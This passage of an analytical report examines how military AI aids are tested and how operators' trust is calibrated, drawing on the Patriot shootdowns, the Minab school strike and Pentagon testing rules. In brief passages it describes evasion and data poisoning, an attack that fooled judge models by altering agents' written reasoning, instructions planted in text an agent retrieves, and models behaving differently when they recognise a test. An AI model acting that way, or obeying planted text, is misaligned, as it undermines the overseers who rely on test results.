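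CaTE, the Pentagon's calibrated-trust center, defines calibrated trust as a process in which people working with automation strive towards an ideal state, where they place an appropriate amount of trust in it given its strengths and weaknesses. The definition appears in *CaTE Guidebook for TEVV of LAWS* (Mellinger, Brooks and colleagues, 2025), which covers testing lethal autonomous weapons. It suits a training programme, because people need to adjust their trust for as long as they use the system. It is harder to use in a pass-or-fail test, because a crew could be striving towards the ideal and still be far from it.

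Liebherr and colleagues define calibrated trust relative to particular users and scenarios. One analyst's trust in the aid over forest is calibrated if it matches how trustworthy the aid actually is there. Trust in the aid as a whole is calibrated only if this holds for every user and scenario, a standard few real systems could meet. A tester could still use the narrower definition to report results separately for each crew and terrain.

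None of the three definitions includes a way to compare trust with trustworthiness. If an analyst rates their trust at five out of seven and the aid finds 92 per cent of launchers, no formula shows whether the two figures match. Testers therefore usually have to look at what people do with the system's outputs.

Over-trust means trusting a system more than it deserves, and under-trust means trusting it less than it deserves. An over-trusting analyst confirms grain silos as launchers. An under-trusting one repeats work that the aid has already done well, or stops using the aid. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject useful ones. Kahn and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. In an error of commission, the analyst follows a wrong output and confirms a lorry as a launcher. In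 an error of omission, the analyst fails to report a launcher because the aid did not mark the image.

### When rejecting an output helps

Suppose an aid is right 900 times in 1,000 and three crews use it differently. A crew errs when it rejects a correct output or accepts a wrong one. The last column shows how many decisions each crew would get right if it kept the same habits with an aid that is right only 600 times in 1,000.

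| Crew | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Right decisions | Right decisions with the worse aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 900 | 0 | 900 | 600 |
| Selective | 850 | 60 | 910 | 807 |
| Suspicious | 700 | 90 | 790 | 827 |

The suspicious crew catches the most errors but does worst with the better aid, because it also rejects 200 correct outputs. Rejecting outputs improves the total only if more than half of the rejected ones are wrong. This is true for the selective crew, which rejects 110 outputs, 60 of them wrong, but not for the suspicious crew, which rejects 290, 90 of them wrong. With the worse aid, the suspicious crew does best, so testers cannot tell from a crew's rejection rate alone whether it trusts too little.

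The assumption about rejected outputs fits yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a marked vehicle is a launcher, but not a tool that names the type of vehicle, because an analyst who correctly rejects "tank" could still choose the wrong alternative. The table also gives all errors equal weight. If the 1,000 outputs are boxes and the army considers one missed launcher as bad as twenty false alarms, the crew that accepts everything does best. It has 100 false alarms, while the selective crew's 50 misses and 40 false alarms are as bad as 1,040 false alarms. If each false alarm could lead to a strike on civilians, the army might weight the errors the other way, and the suspicious crew could do best. The appropriate level of reliance therefore depends on the mission as well as the aid.

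### Measuring trust and reliance

Testers can see operators' reliance in these decisions, but not their trust. Razin and Alexander cite research in which too much information from a system raised operators' workload until they had to rely on it, whether or not they trusted it. They also describe simulated emergencies in which people followed robots that they had seen make dangerous mistakes. An analyst may also trust the aid but reject its advice on hard images because they trust their own eyes more. Testers who measured only reliance could mistake overwork for trust, while those who measured only trust would not know whether it affected anyone's decisions.

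| Measure | For the launcher aid | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Analysts rate their trust before, during and after a shift | Attitudes they are not aware of, and whether they act on their stated trust |
| Behaviour | Testers count how often analysts confirm a box without zooming in, and how often they search unmarked images | The reason, which may be trust, fatigue or lack of time |
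| Physiology | Sensors record heart rate or eye movements | Whether the aid or the general stress of the work caused the reaction |

Razin and Alexander recommend combining these measures. They count more than 60 published questionnaires on trust in automation, robots and computers, and the evidence that these are consistent, valid and usable varies widely. Some produce a single score for how much a person trusts a system. Others divide trust into parts, such as belief in the system's ability and belief in its designers' intentions, which helps explain the score. Researchers can repeat short questionnaires during a task, while long ones collect more detail, but people tire and answer them less carefully.

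The Army's armaments laboratory tried to write a better questionnaire for measuring trust in weapons. Mezzacappa and colleagues argue that general trust questionnaires do not capture trust in battle, partly because researchers validated them mainly on civilians or on young service members with little operational experience. With advice from experienced soldiers, the laboratory wrote questions about whether a soldier would prefer the AI or a "battle buddy" for tasks such as giving covering fire or avoiding friendly casualties. The whole programme drew on 114 soldiers at six events.

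The laboratory then used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together, on data from three of the events. It found four groups, three of which made sense. One covered whether the system followed the mission plan and functioned properly, another whether it was negligent or dangerous, and a third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained positively worded questions about trust, but the answers ran in the opposite direction from what the laboratory expected. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version might not be a clear measure of trust, and partly blamed questions that were confusing or asked two things at once. A program that had already used the scores to compare two weapons could not be sure that the scores reflected differences in trust.

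The laboratory's live-fire event was closer to a test of calibration. Eighteen soldiers in three groups used an armed drone, which succeeded more often for some groups than for others. If their trust was calibrated, soldiers who saw it succeed more often should have trusted it more. The event ended when all three drones had broken. A four-legged armed robot also malfunctioned before two of its six users could finish practising. The paper does not report how trust changed, because analysis was still under way in 2025.

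### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented military case of over-trust involves Patriot, an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and classifies them by computer. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an account by an Army psychologist who had worked on the system for more than 35 years. The rules for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system designed to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where mistaken identity is much more likely. Early studies found that the rules could not handle ambiguous aircraft reliably, so when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

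That changed in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for operators to control each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. Patriot's performance is disputed, but the Army regarded it as a success despite reports of close calls with friendly aircraft and the failure that killed 28 soldiers. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against relying on automatic mode, but did not persuade the Army. Over the next decade, the Army put less experienced crews on the system and gave them less training. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default.

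Testing before the 2003 invasion of Iraq covered few situations involving friendly aircraft. Razin and Alexander list a few test interceptions of aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft in tracking exercises, and hundreds of simulated flights. Coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties during the war, many with features the tests had not included.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the British inquiry, reported in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world rather than those Iraq was known to have.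 The battery sent a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not answer because its equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The operators had about one minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement and its training. The Ministry of Defence found that the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and "trust the Patriot system", but had not concentrated on teaching them to identify false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew also lacked a full picture of the surrounding air traffic.

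After the Tornado's loss, commanders left the Patriot system in automatic mode but kept launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before firing. Then the radar registered electromagnetic interference as a ballistic missile. A tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, but the Patriot missile's seeker found a US Navy F-18, and the pilot died.

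According to Razin and Alexander, Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged in 2003, so a crew judging by those engagements would have seen no failures. But nine successes in nine independent trials show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that reliability is at least about 72 per cent, and they are no evidence that the system can recognise a friendly aircraft. Hawley counts eleven engagements, including the two shootdowns of friendly aircraft, which make up nearly one in five.

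Over-trust was only part of the cause. The general who asked the Army Research Laboratory for a review in 2004 was worried about "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, and Hawley agrees that it was a major contributor. But the British inquiry also identified the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the Tornado's faulty equipment, missing codes at the battery and poor planning of air routes. Over-trust also explains the Tornado engagement better than the F-18 one. The commanders who put launchers on standby had already stopped trusting the computer completely, and the director misjudged what the order would do. Razin and Alexander believe operators had time to stop both engagements, but Hawley thinks the Army relied on hindsight when it reached that conclusion about the F-18.

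The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then went to the opposite extreme and barred the batteries from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain permission, so the order effectively removed Patriot from the fight. No more missiles came. The Army later added similar incidents to its training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications, but by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened the training.

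A human bias against automation can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with AEGIS, a similar Navy system whose training and doctrine favour human judgment. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, which carried AEGIS, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, under great stress, reported it as military and descending. A handful of accidents cannot show which policy is safer, but a general preference for the human or the machine is not the same as knowing when each is likely to be wrong.

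### Testing who follows AI advice

Accident inquiries start from failures, so they cannot show how often people rely on a system correctly. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and the aircraft's features were partly or completely hidden.

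In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which the instructions described as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. The advice was correct or incorrect at random. Overall, participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time.

Horowitz and Kahn expected that people who knew a little about AI would rely on it most. They combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. The estimated chance of people switching their answer after AI advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25 per cent in the middle, and fell to 16 per cent at the top. For familiarity alone, the chance rose more steeply, from 19 to 29 per cent, then fell to 22 per cent.

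Self-confidence also affected how often people switched their answers. After AI advice, people who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by only about 2 percentage points, and this did not improve calibration because the advice was right or wrong at random under either description. A contractor's assurance that testers had approved the launcher aid could likewise increase analysts' reliance on it without helping them spot its errors.

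Users should change a wrong answer after good advice, so switching is not the same as automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn's main results combine good and bad switches. A supplementary analysis comes closer to measuring calibration by comparing switches from wrong to right with switches from right to wrong. Among people with low self-confidence, the share of these switches that were improvements rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased.

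The curve is also uncertain at high levels of knowledge, because only 25 of 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions perfectly. The experiment compared different people, so it does not show that a course in AI would move one person along the curve. In a later article on nuclear strategy, Horowitz (2026) suggests that automation bias may become less likely as knowledge and experience of AI grow. The experiment gives some support for this in the long run, but it also suggests that people who go from no knowledge to a little may rely on AI more before they get better at judging when to rely on it.

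The participants were members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little, because fairly junior personnel would do such a task and there is no reason to expect them to do it differently. That is plausible for beginners, but a trained imagery analyst has practised on the same kinds of vehicle and may know a particular aid well. General familiarity with AI is a poor substitute for that experience. To predict how its own analysts would behave, an army would need to repeat the experiment with them, using its own aid and realistic error rates.

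### Whether explanations help

Kim Sablon, whose office sponsored the calibrated-trust center, said in Carnegie Mellon University's announcement that people have to understand an AI system's capabilities and limitations to use it responsibly. Explanations from the system would probably help people judge it better, but Razin and Alexander call it a myth that more transparency or explanation automatically increases trust. An accurate account of a poor system's failures ought to make people trust it less.

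Explanations do not always improve calibration. In the research that Razin and Alexander review, explanations sometimes reduced trust in systems that deserved it, because they confused operators or added to their workload. Simplified explanations that misrepresented how a system reached its output could push trust too high or too low, and some explanations led people to rely on the system too much. Many explanation methods rest on the assumption that users will examine each explanation critically. Research suggests that people often decide whether to believe the AI based on a general impression of it, so the appearance of transparency can be enough to reassure them.

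Suppose the launcher aid highlights the shapes that prompted each box. A grain silo and a missile can both be long cylinders, so the highlight may look convincing either way. The selective crew might accept 880 correct outputs with highlights instead of 850 without them, but reject only 20 wrong ones instead of 60. It would trust the aid more but get 900 decisions right instead of 910. Testers would discover this only if they counted correct and wrong outputs separately, with and without the highlights.

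Razin and Alexander find stronger evidence that people who can predict how a system will behave tend to have better-calibrated trust in its abilities. An analyst could learn to predict the aid's behavior from a list of the terrain where it fails, or from practice images that include its typical mistakes, without knowing how the model works. Hawley likewise recommends training crews on difficult cases and building their trust gradually through experience. Most of the studies in Razin and Alexander's review predate current language models, whose fluent written explanations may persuade people more easily than a highlighted shape does. Their evidence therefore supports testing each explanation with its users more than it supports any general rule that explanations help or harm.

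### Whether trust belongs in a definition of the system

Critics can object that calibrated trust describes people and so doesn't belong in a definition of a trustworthy system. If an analyst hears a false rumour about the launcher aid and stops using it, the aid has not become less trustworthy. Including trust in the definition could also let a contractor blame users for a bad product. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to attack as "upstream design problems, not operator problems". ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a force fields a system, and it wants certification before the government awards a contract.

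The opposing view is that the user is part of the system. *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report on a 2021 workshop from the University of Maryland laboratory ARLIS, recommends evaluating the human and the machine together. It argues that testers who ignore the operator have not properly evaluated the whole system, and that testers should check, among other things, whether operators rely on the tool inappropriately. The AEGIS and Patriot cases support this view, because two services ran similar technology with different training and doctrine, and their crews relied on it differently. The cases also suggest that ARI overstates how much is fixed when a system is fielded.

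The critics are right that a crew's present level of trust should not decide whether the aid is trustworthy. But how easily a trained crew can calibrate its trust depends partly on the aid's design. Suppose two aids each give 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are correct. One makes all 100 of its errors among the 150 outputs it gives in snow. A crew that learns this and rejects every output in snow will make 950 right decisions. The other aid's errors follow no pattern a person can detect. A crew that rejects 150 of its outputs at random will make 780 right decisions on average.

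An evaluator can treat that difference as a property of the aid and measure it by watching representative analysts use the aid after standard training. A commander deciding whether a particular crew is ready for a mission also needs a separate assessment of how much that crew currently trusts the aid.

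## Operating conditions, enemy action and model updates

The launcher aid does well over open desert and badly over forest, so a single recall figure would mislead crews in both places. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026), testers collect evidence from a particular version of a system, under particular conditions, on a sample of cases and with chosen measures. The evidence supports a claim about the fielded system only as far as all four match real use, and someone has to argue that they do.

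### How changed conditions move the figures

Terrain, weather and the sensor all affect how a launcher appears in an image. Recall usually falls when images no longer resemble the training images, and the false-alarm rate may rise. Declines in performance can be steep, as in the 2026 study that added hazards to AI agents' tasks, where the best models' success rate halved.

New hardware can have a similar effect. If the army shrinks the model so it can run aboard the drone, the smaller model may make different mistakes. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems requires testers to consider how compressing or converting a model affects it on each platform.

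Conditions also combine. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, three flying heights and two cameras make 120 combinations, so a test with 300 launchers has an average of two or three for each. The manual suggests checking which combinations the force will meet where it operates but are missing from the test set. A set with snowy fields and summer forests, for example, may contain no snowy forest.

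A different mix of targets can change the results even if every image is as clear as in the test. Suppose the aid finds 95 per cent of an enemy's old launchers but 60 per cent of a newer type, and nine in ten launchers in the test were old. Its tested recall is 91.5 per cent. Once half the enemy's launchers are the newer type, recall drops to 77.5 per cent, although the aid finds each type as often as before. If testers report recall for each type, a commander can recalculate overall recall as the mix changes.

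Stale data is harder to notice because measured performance may not change. Suppose the aid also uses a list of known launcher sites, and 3 per cent of the sites change use each year. After seven years, about 19 per cent of the entries are wrong. A tester who scores the aid against the same list will still find a perfect match. Only newer evidence from outside the list, such as a recent photograph, can reveal the errors.

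New users will get different results from the model even though its recall stays the same. Their results depend on their training and on how fast they have to work. A trial that gives analysts five minutes to check each box is weak evidence of how well they would check boxes that arrive every minute.

### The school strike at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel began their war on Iran, a missile strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that at least 175 people had died. A United Nations mission later counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

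American forces were using the Maven Smart System, software that grew out of the Maven project. The data company Palantir has been the project's main industry partner since shortly after Google withdrew in 2018, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on the system to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

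As of late October, the United States had published no official finding on the cause. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, and lawmakers demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The UN mission concluded that there were grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, but that legal judgment does not settle what the software did.

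Information about the cause comes from press reports that rely largely on unnamed officials. The most detailed summary is 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of an American report. It says Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI. Analysts had classified the site as military years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which directed the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information.

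A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

Other reports place the blame differently. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. It added that reviewers with only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not played a decisive part. But according to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, because relying too much on software is a human error.

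If the press accounts are right, testers who examined each part separately might have found little wrong.

| Part | What press reports describe | What a separate test might have found |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The record still listed a military site after its use had changed | The entry was right when analysts made it |
| Software | Maven used the record and did not flag it as outdated | It processed the record as designed |
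| Human checking | Reviewers saw nothing that contradicted the record | They judged correctly from what they had |

The staff expected a warning, and the company says warnings were not its job. Both accounts may be accurate, in which case each side left the check to the other. A requirement could have assigned the check, for example by stating that the system must flag any site whose record is older than the newest image of that site. Testers could then have planted outdated records and counted how many reached an approved target list.

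The pace of the Iran war was also an operating condition. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, though many people shared the work. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. A test at a slower pace could have missed that problem.

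Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). If AI now performs the check that some staff had wrongly assumed it already did, that new function needs its own test.

### Why an enemy breaks the statistics

An enemy who learns that the launcher aid performs poorly in snow can wait for snow before moving launchers, whereas the aid's weakness has no effect on how often it snows.

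Estimates from repeated trials rest on the assumption that each kind of case will turn up as often in future use as it did in the tests. When nobody is trying to fool the system, geography, weather and routine set those frequencies, but an enemy can choose them. If an aid has 95 per cent recall in tests because it finds every launcher except those under netting, an enemy who nets all the launchers reduces its recall to zero.

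More tests of the same sort do not solve this. A long run of successes only puts an upper limit on how often the aid fails on cases like those tested. Even if that limit is 1 per cent, an enemy who finds one kind of case that makes the aid fail can repeat it as often as they like, against every copy of the model.

Decoys lower precision instead. In the earlier example with 2,000 launchers, 1,900 of the aid's 2,300 alarms were correct, or 83 per cent. Suppose the enemy puts out one decoy for each launcher and the aid marks 90 per cent of the decoys as launchers. That adds 1,800 false alarms, and precision drops to 46 per cent. Recall stays at 95 per cent, so a report that gave only recall would show no change.

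The enemy cannot adapt freely, because netting costs money and slows a launcher's crew, and the enemy has to discover that it works. Testers who play the enemy can measure how long they need to find a successful trick, what it costs and how far it lowers recall. The result covers only the tricks they tried with the knowledge they had, but it is far more informative than an average over images without countermeasures.

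The Defense Department's manual requires this kind of testing under the heading of survivability and lethality. Tests must include evasion (deceiving the system into wrong results) and data poisoning (tampering with the data used to train, validate or test it). Poisoning can therefore corrupt the test results as well as the model. The manual also lists interrogation and extraction but defines them loosely. It defines interrogation as questioning an AI system to obtain information or responses, which describes any ordinary use of a chatbot. A tester would need to specify which questions count as an attack and what information the system must not reveal.

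Developers increasingly use one language model to judge the recorded work of another, and an enemy may also be able to attack the judging model. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, who altered an agent's written reasoning but left its actions unchanged. The judges' false-positive rate rose by up to 90 per cent, which means that scores can improve when the work has not. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend using these judges to explore results and sort cases rather than to certify a system.

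### What an update does to old evidence

Armies have to update models, partly because enemies adapt. But test results for the old model apply to a retrained or replacement model only if someone can show why they should.

Testers can check an updated model by running the old and new versions on the same representative images and counting how often they disagree. If the old version was wrong about 5 per cent of vehicles and the two disagree about 2 per cent, the new version is wrong about 7 per cent at most, apart from sampling error. Testers do not have to label the images. However, this limit on overall error still allows many errors on a rare type of vehicle. In a region with 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them launchers, 2 per cent is 200 vehicles, which could include every launcher. The comparison also shows nothing about kinds of image that testers did not include.

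Under the manual, programs should decide in advance which changes will trigger new tests, watch for drift in the incoming data, and be able to return to an earlier version if the new one causes problems. Triggers can include a new sensor, a new data feed or a change in the threat. Each program sets its own thresholds.

An update that makes an AI aid more accurate on average can make its crew's decisions less accurate. A crew might get 950 of 1,000 decisions right by rejecting all 150 of the aid's outputs in snow, where the aid makes all 100 of its errors. An update then fixes the snow errors but introduces 50 errors at dusk, raising the aid's correct outputs from 900 to 950. If nobody tells the crew, it will reject 150 correct outputs in snow and accept 50 wrong ones at dusk, and only 800 of its decisions will be right.

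Ferrario and Hatherley call this problem "update opacity", a term Hatherley introduced in 2025. It occurs when expert users cannot explain why a new version gives a different output from the old one for the same input. Sometimes nobody recorded the relevant information. Sometimes it is buried in technical documents, or users can find it but cannot understand it in the time they have, as when an analyst on a night shift would need to read forty pages of release notes.

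Ferrario and Hatherley reject the simplest remedies. Announcing every change would overwhelm users, announcing none would leave them relying on habits that fit an older version, and stopping updates would let the system become outdated as conditions change. They propose tracking several aspects of a system's trustworthiness over time and telling each group of users about a change only when it passes a set threshold. For the launcher aid, the crew might be told about any terrain where recall has changed by more than five points, while engineers receive the full record.

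The European Union's AI Act already requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", which means a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance, or a change to its intended purpose. As Ferrario and Hatherley point out, a permitted change can still alter how people should rely on the system. The update in the snow example might pass the legal test and still lead the crew to make 150 fewer right decisions. Their proposal leaves the hard choice to whoever sets the thresholds, and they illustrate it with a medical example rather than a trial with users.

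### Thirty days to deploy

In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Defense Department, ordered its AI office to have the latest commercial models available to the force within 30 days of public release. The order appears in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), which also makes this speed a primary criterion for buying models. Because the order covers leading commercial models, it applies more directly to planning assistants than to a specially trained launcher detector.

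Some tests fit easily into 30 days, since a computer can put thousands of stored questions to a new model in a day. Tests that need people take longer. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 99.9 per cent of an assistant's plans are sound, testers need 2,995 independent plans without a bad one. If an officer takes half an hour to judge each plan, that is about 1,500 hours, or a month's work for nine or ten officers. Field tests also depend on the season and on when troops are free, so testers cannot try a model released in June in northern snow by July.

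Hegseth argues for speed on the grounds that an old model is also a risk. The strategy describes commercial models as becoming more capable and more robust every day, and calls for updates faster than an enemy can adapt. If the enemy has started covering its launchers with nets, an army that spends a year testing the correction leaves its crews with an aid known to fail. Early use also produces evidence about real tasks that laboratories lack. On this view, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

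The strategy gives no measurements to support that comparison, and whether it holds probably depends on the job. If a new model drafts worse letters, staff lose some time and will soon notice the problem, but if it overlooks a school, people may die before anyone notices. Frequent replacement also gives users less time to learn each version's weaknesses. The case for retesting is therefore strongest where errors are serious and users get little feedback.

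It is unclear how much testing the department is prepared to give up. The strategy calls for eliminating "blockers" in several areas, including test and evaluation, which could mean helping testers work faster or doing less testing. In a speech that month, reported by Air University, Hegseth called barriers in testing and other areas "operational risks". A new board can waive requirements that do not come from statute, presumably including much of the operational-testing manual but not the tests that Congress requires by law. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, expects shorter timelines for testing and authorisation.

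Speed and retesting conflict less if testers prepare before a model arrives. GAO has recommended involving testers in acquisition strategies and testing weapons repeatedly during development. Ferrario and Hatherley describe a similar arrangement for American medical software, in which the maker states beforehand what changes it expects and how it will check them. An army could keep a hidden set of test images and a trained panel of officers ready, release a new model first for low-risk work, and extend its use as results come in. It could then meet the 30-day aim for some jobs while it continued testing the model for others.

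### Language models and agents

The department's operational-testing manual, which took effect in December 2024, focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples. The launcher aid fits that description. The manual excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types until testing procedures for them mature. That exclusion appears to remain in force in late 2026, though this is hard to confirm from public records. No revision of the manual has been found, although the *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, records changes to other acquisition rules as late as April 2026.

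The manual is not entirely consistent, because it excludes language models but tells testers to plan for "hallucinations", which it defines as a fault in generated content. Language models that programs buy through the normal process are still subject to operational testing under the department's general instruction, but their testers lack procedures written for that kind of AI.

In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight. That August, Richard and colleagues asked whether existing methods could support such a promise. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, identified eight assumptions behind the practices, and concluded that AI agents weaken all eight.

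Several of the problems arise because an agent chooses its own steps. Suppose a planning agent recommends moving a maintenance unit between support areas and also moving a unit that is protecting the main attack, which begins in an hour. A tester who samples one case from the category "unit moved" could easily miss the dangerous one. The agent also chooses what to read, so it may consult different sources when testers compare its picture of the sea in fog and in clear weather. The testers then cannot easily tell whether the fog or the sources caused a difference. Because the agent chooses what to read, an enemy can also plant instructions in text it is likely to retrieve.

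When an AI agent has memory, the evidence from its testing can go out of date without any declared update. An agent that tracks ships across successive watches may pass on its earlier guesses along with real observations. Its behaviour may then differ from what testers saw, but nothing prompts a retest because its software has not changed. Clearing the memory would restore the tested state but would also remove the continuity the navy wanted.

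An agent may also reorder its priorities, either because new intelligence justifies it or because the agent has misunderstood the commander, and an outside observer may not be able to tell which. When several agents work together, their plans may each be sound alone but conflict because they assume the same trucks are in different places. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

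Richard and colleagues did not measure how often such failures happen. They ran no experiments and inferred most of the problems from the properties of agents and the logic of the tests, informed by a dozen interviews. They acknowledge that classified programs may have solved some of these problems. Their evidence shows a gap in published methods, but it cannot show that a particular agent is unsafe.

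They think testers can still support narrower claims. A report could state how much a planning agent's plans vary between runs in one advisory role, instead of calling the agent reliable. Separate software could block specified actions unless an officer had authorised them. Self-driving cars offer a partial model, because their makers state the weather, roads and speeds each car is designed for. Battlefield conditions are harder to describe in advance, and the enemy will try to create conditions the description doesn't cover.

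Richard and colleagues recommend addressing what testers cannot establish beforehand by monitoring the system in service, setting conditions under which evidence expires, and naming an owner for the remaining uncertainty. Approval for a planning agent might lapse when its model changes, when staff connect it to a new database, or after 90 days of accumulated memory, whichever comes first. The owner would then have to produce new evidence or withdraw the agent from use.

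## How defence institutions define the words, and who decides

Whoever is accountable for the uncertainty that remains after testing will need an official standard to follow. In their published standards, defence institutions mostly promise that systems will be tested and rarely state how well they must perform. In 2026 the American debate over what the standards mean widened to include who may set limits on military AI.

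### The Pentagon's five principles

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020.

| Principle | Wording |
|---|---|
| Responsible | Personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care, while remaining responsible for" the development, deployment and use of AI |
| Equitable | "The Department will take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities" |
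| Traceable | Relevant personnel "possess an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", with "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation" |
| Reliable | AI capabilities "will have explicit, well-defined uses", and their "safety, security, and effectiveness" will undergo "testing and assurance" within those uses "across their entire life-cycles" |
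| Governable | AI capabilities "fulfill their intended functions", have "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences", and allow people to "disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended behaviour |

The wording for "reliable" adds security and effectiveness to the engineering meaning and requires testing throughout the system's service life. The phrase "explicit, well-defined uses" partly covers the function and conditions that an engineer would state. An army could not field the launcher aid as a general image tool under this principle, because someone would have to specify in writing that it finds launchers over open desert.

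The principle doesn't specify a probability, a period or what counts as failure. Read literally, it doesn't require good results. The aid finds only 55 of every 100 launchers over forest, but it could still meet the principle if the army listed forest as a use and kept testing the aid there. The word "assurance" suggests that the results should justify some confidence, but not how much. The principles are vague because they cover everything from payroll software to armed drones and no single failure rate would suit them all, so each program has to supply its own numbers.

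### How the principles enter an operational test

The Department of Defense manual on operational testing of AI, number 5000.101, requires a program's test strategy to show how the system aligns with all five principles in the context of its mission. Evaluators must later take their evaluation of the principles into account when they judge the system's effectiveness and suitability. Testers of the launcher aid could therefore report under suitability on whether an analyst can switch it off if it starts marking every grain silo, since being able to switch a system off is part of "governable".

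The word "inform" sets only a weak requirement. The manual gives no minimum score for any principle, so evaluators could find the aid poor on "traceable" and still rate it effective and suitable. For specifics, the manual refers testers to the Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of assessments run by the department's AI office.

The manual's glossary also changes some of the principles. It keeps the 2020 wording for "reliable" and adds that such systems "generate consistent and accurate outputs", withstand errors and recover quickly from interruptions. This turns a promise to test into a claim about performance. The aid's results over forest would now count against calling it reliable, though the manual doesn't specify how accurate outputs must be. The definition of "equitable" changes similarly, from the department's 2020 promise of steps to minimise bias to a description of AI that is fair and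 unbiased, which no detector can fully achieve.

The change to the definition of "responsible" looks like careless drafting. In the 2020 version, people exercise judgment and care, while in the glossary "AI capabilities and DoD personnel" exercise them together. An official who followed the glossary's wording could count the launcher aid's own output as part of the human judgment that the principle was meant to protect.

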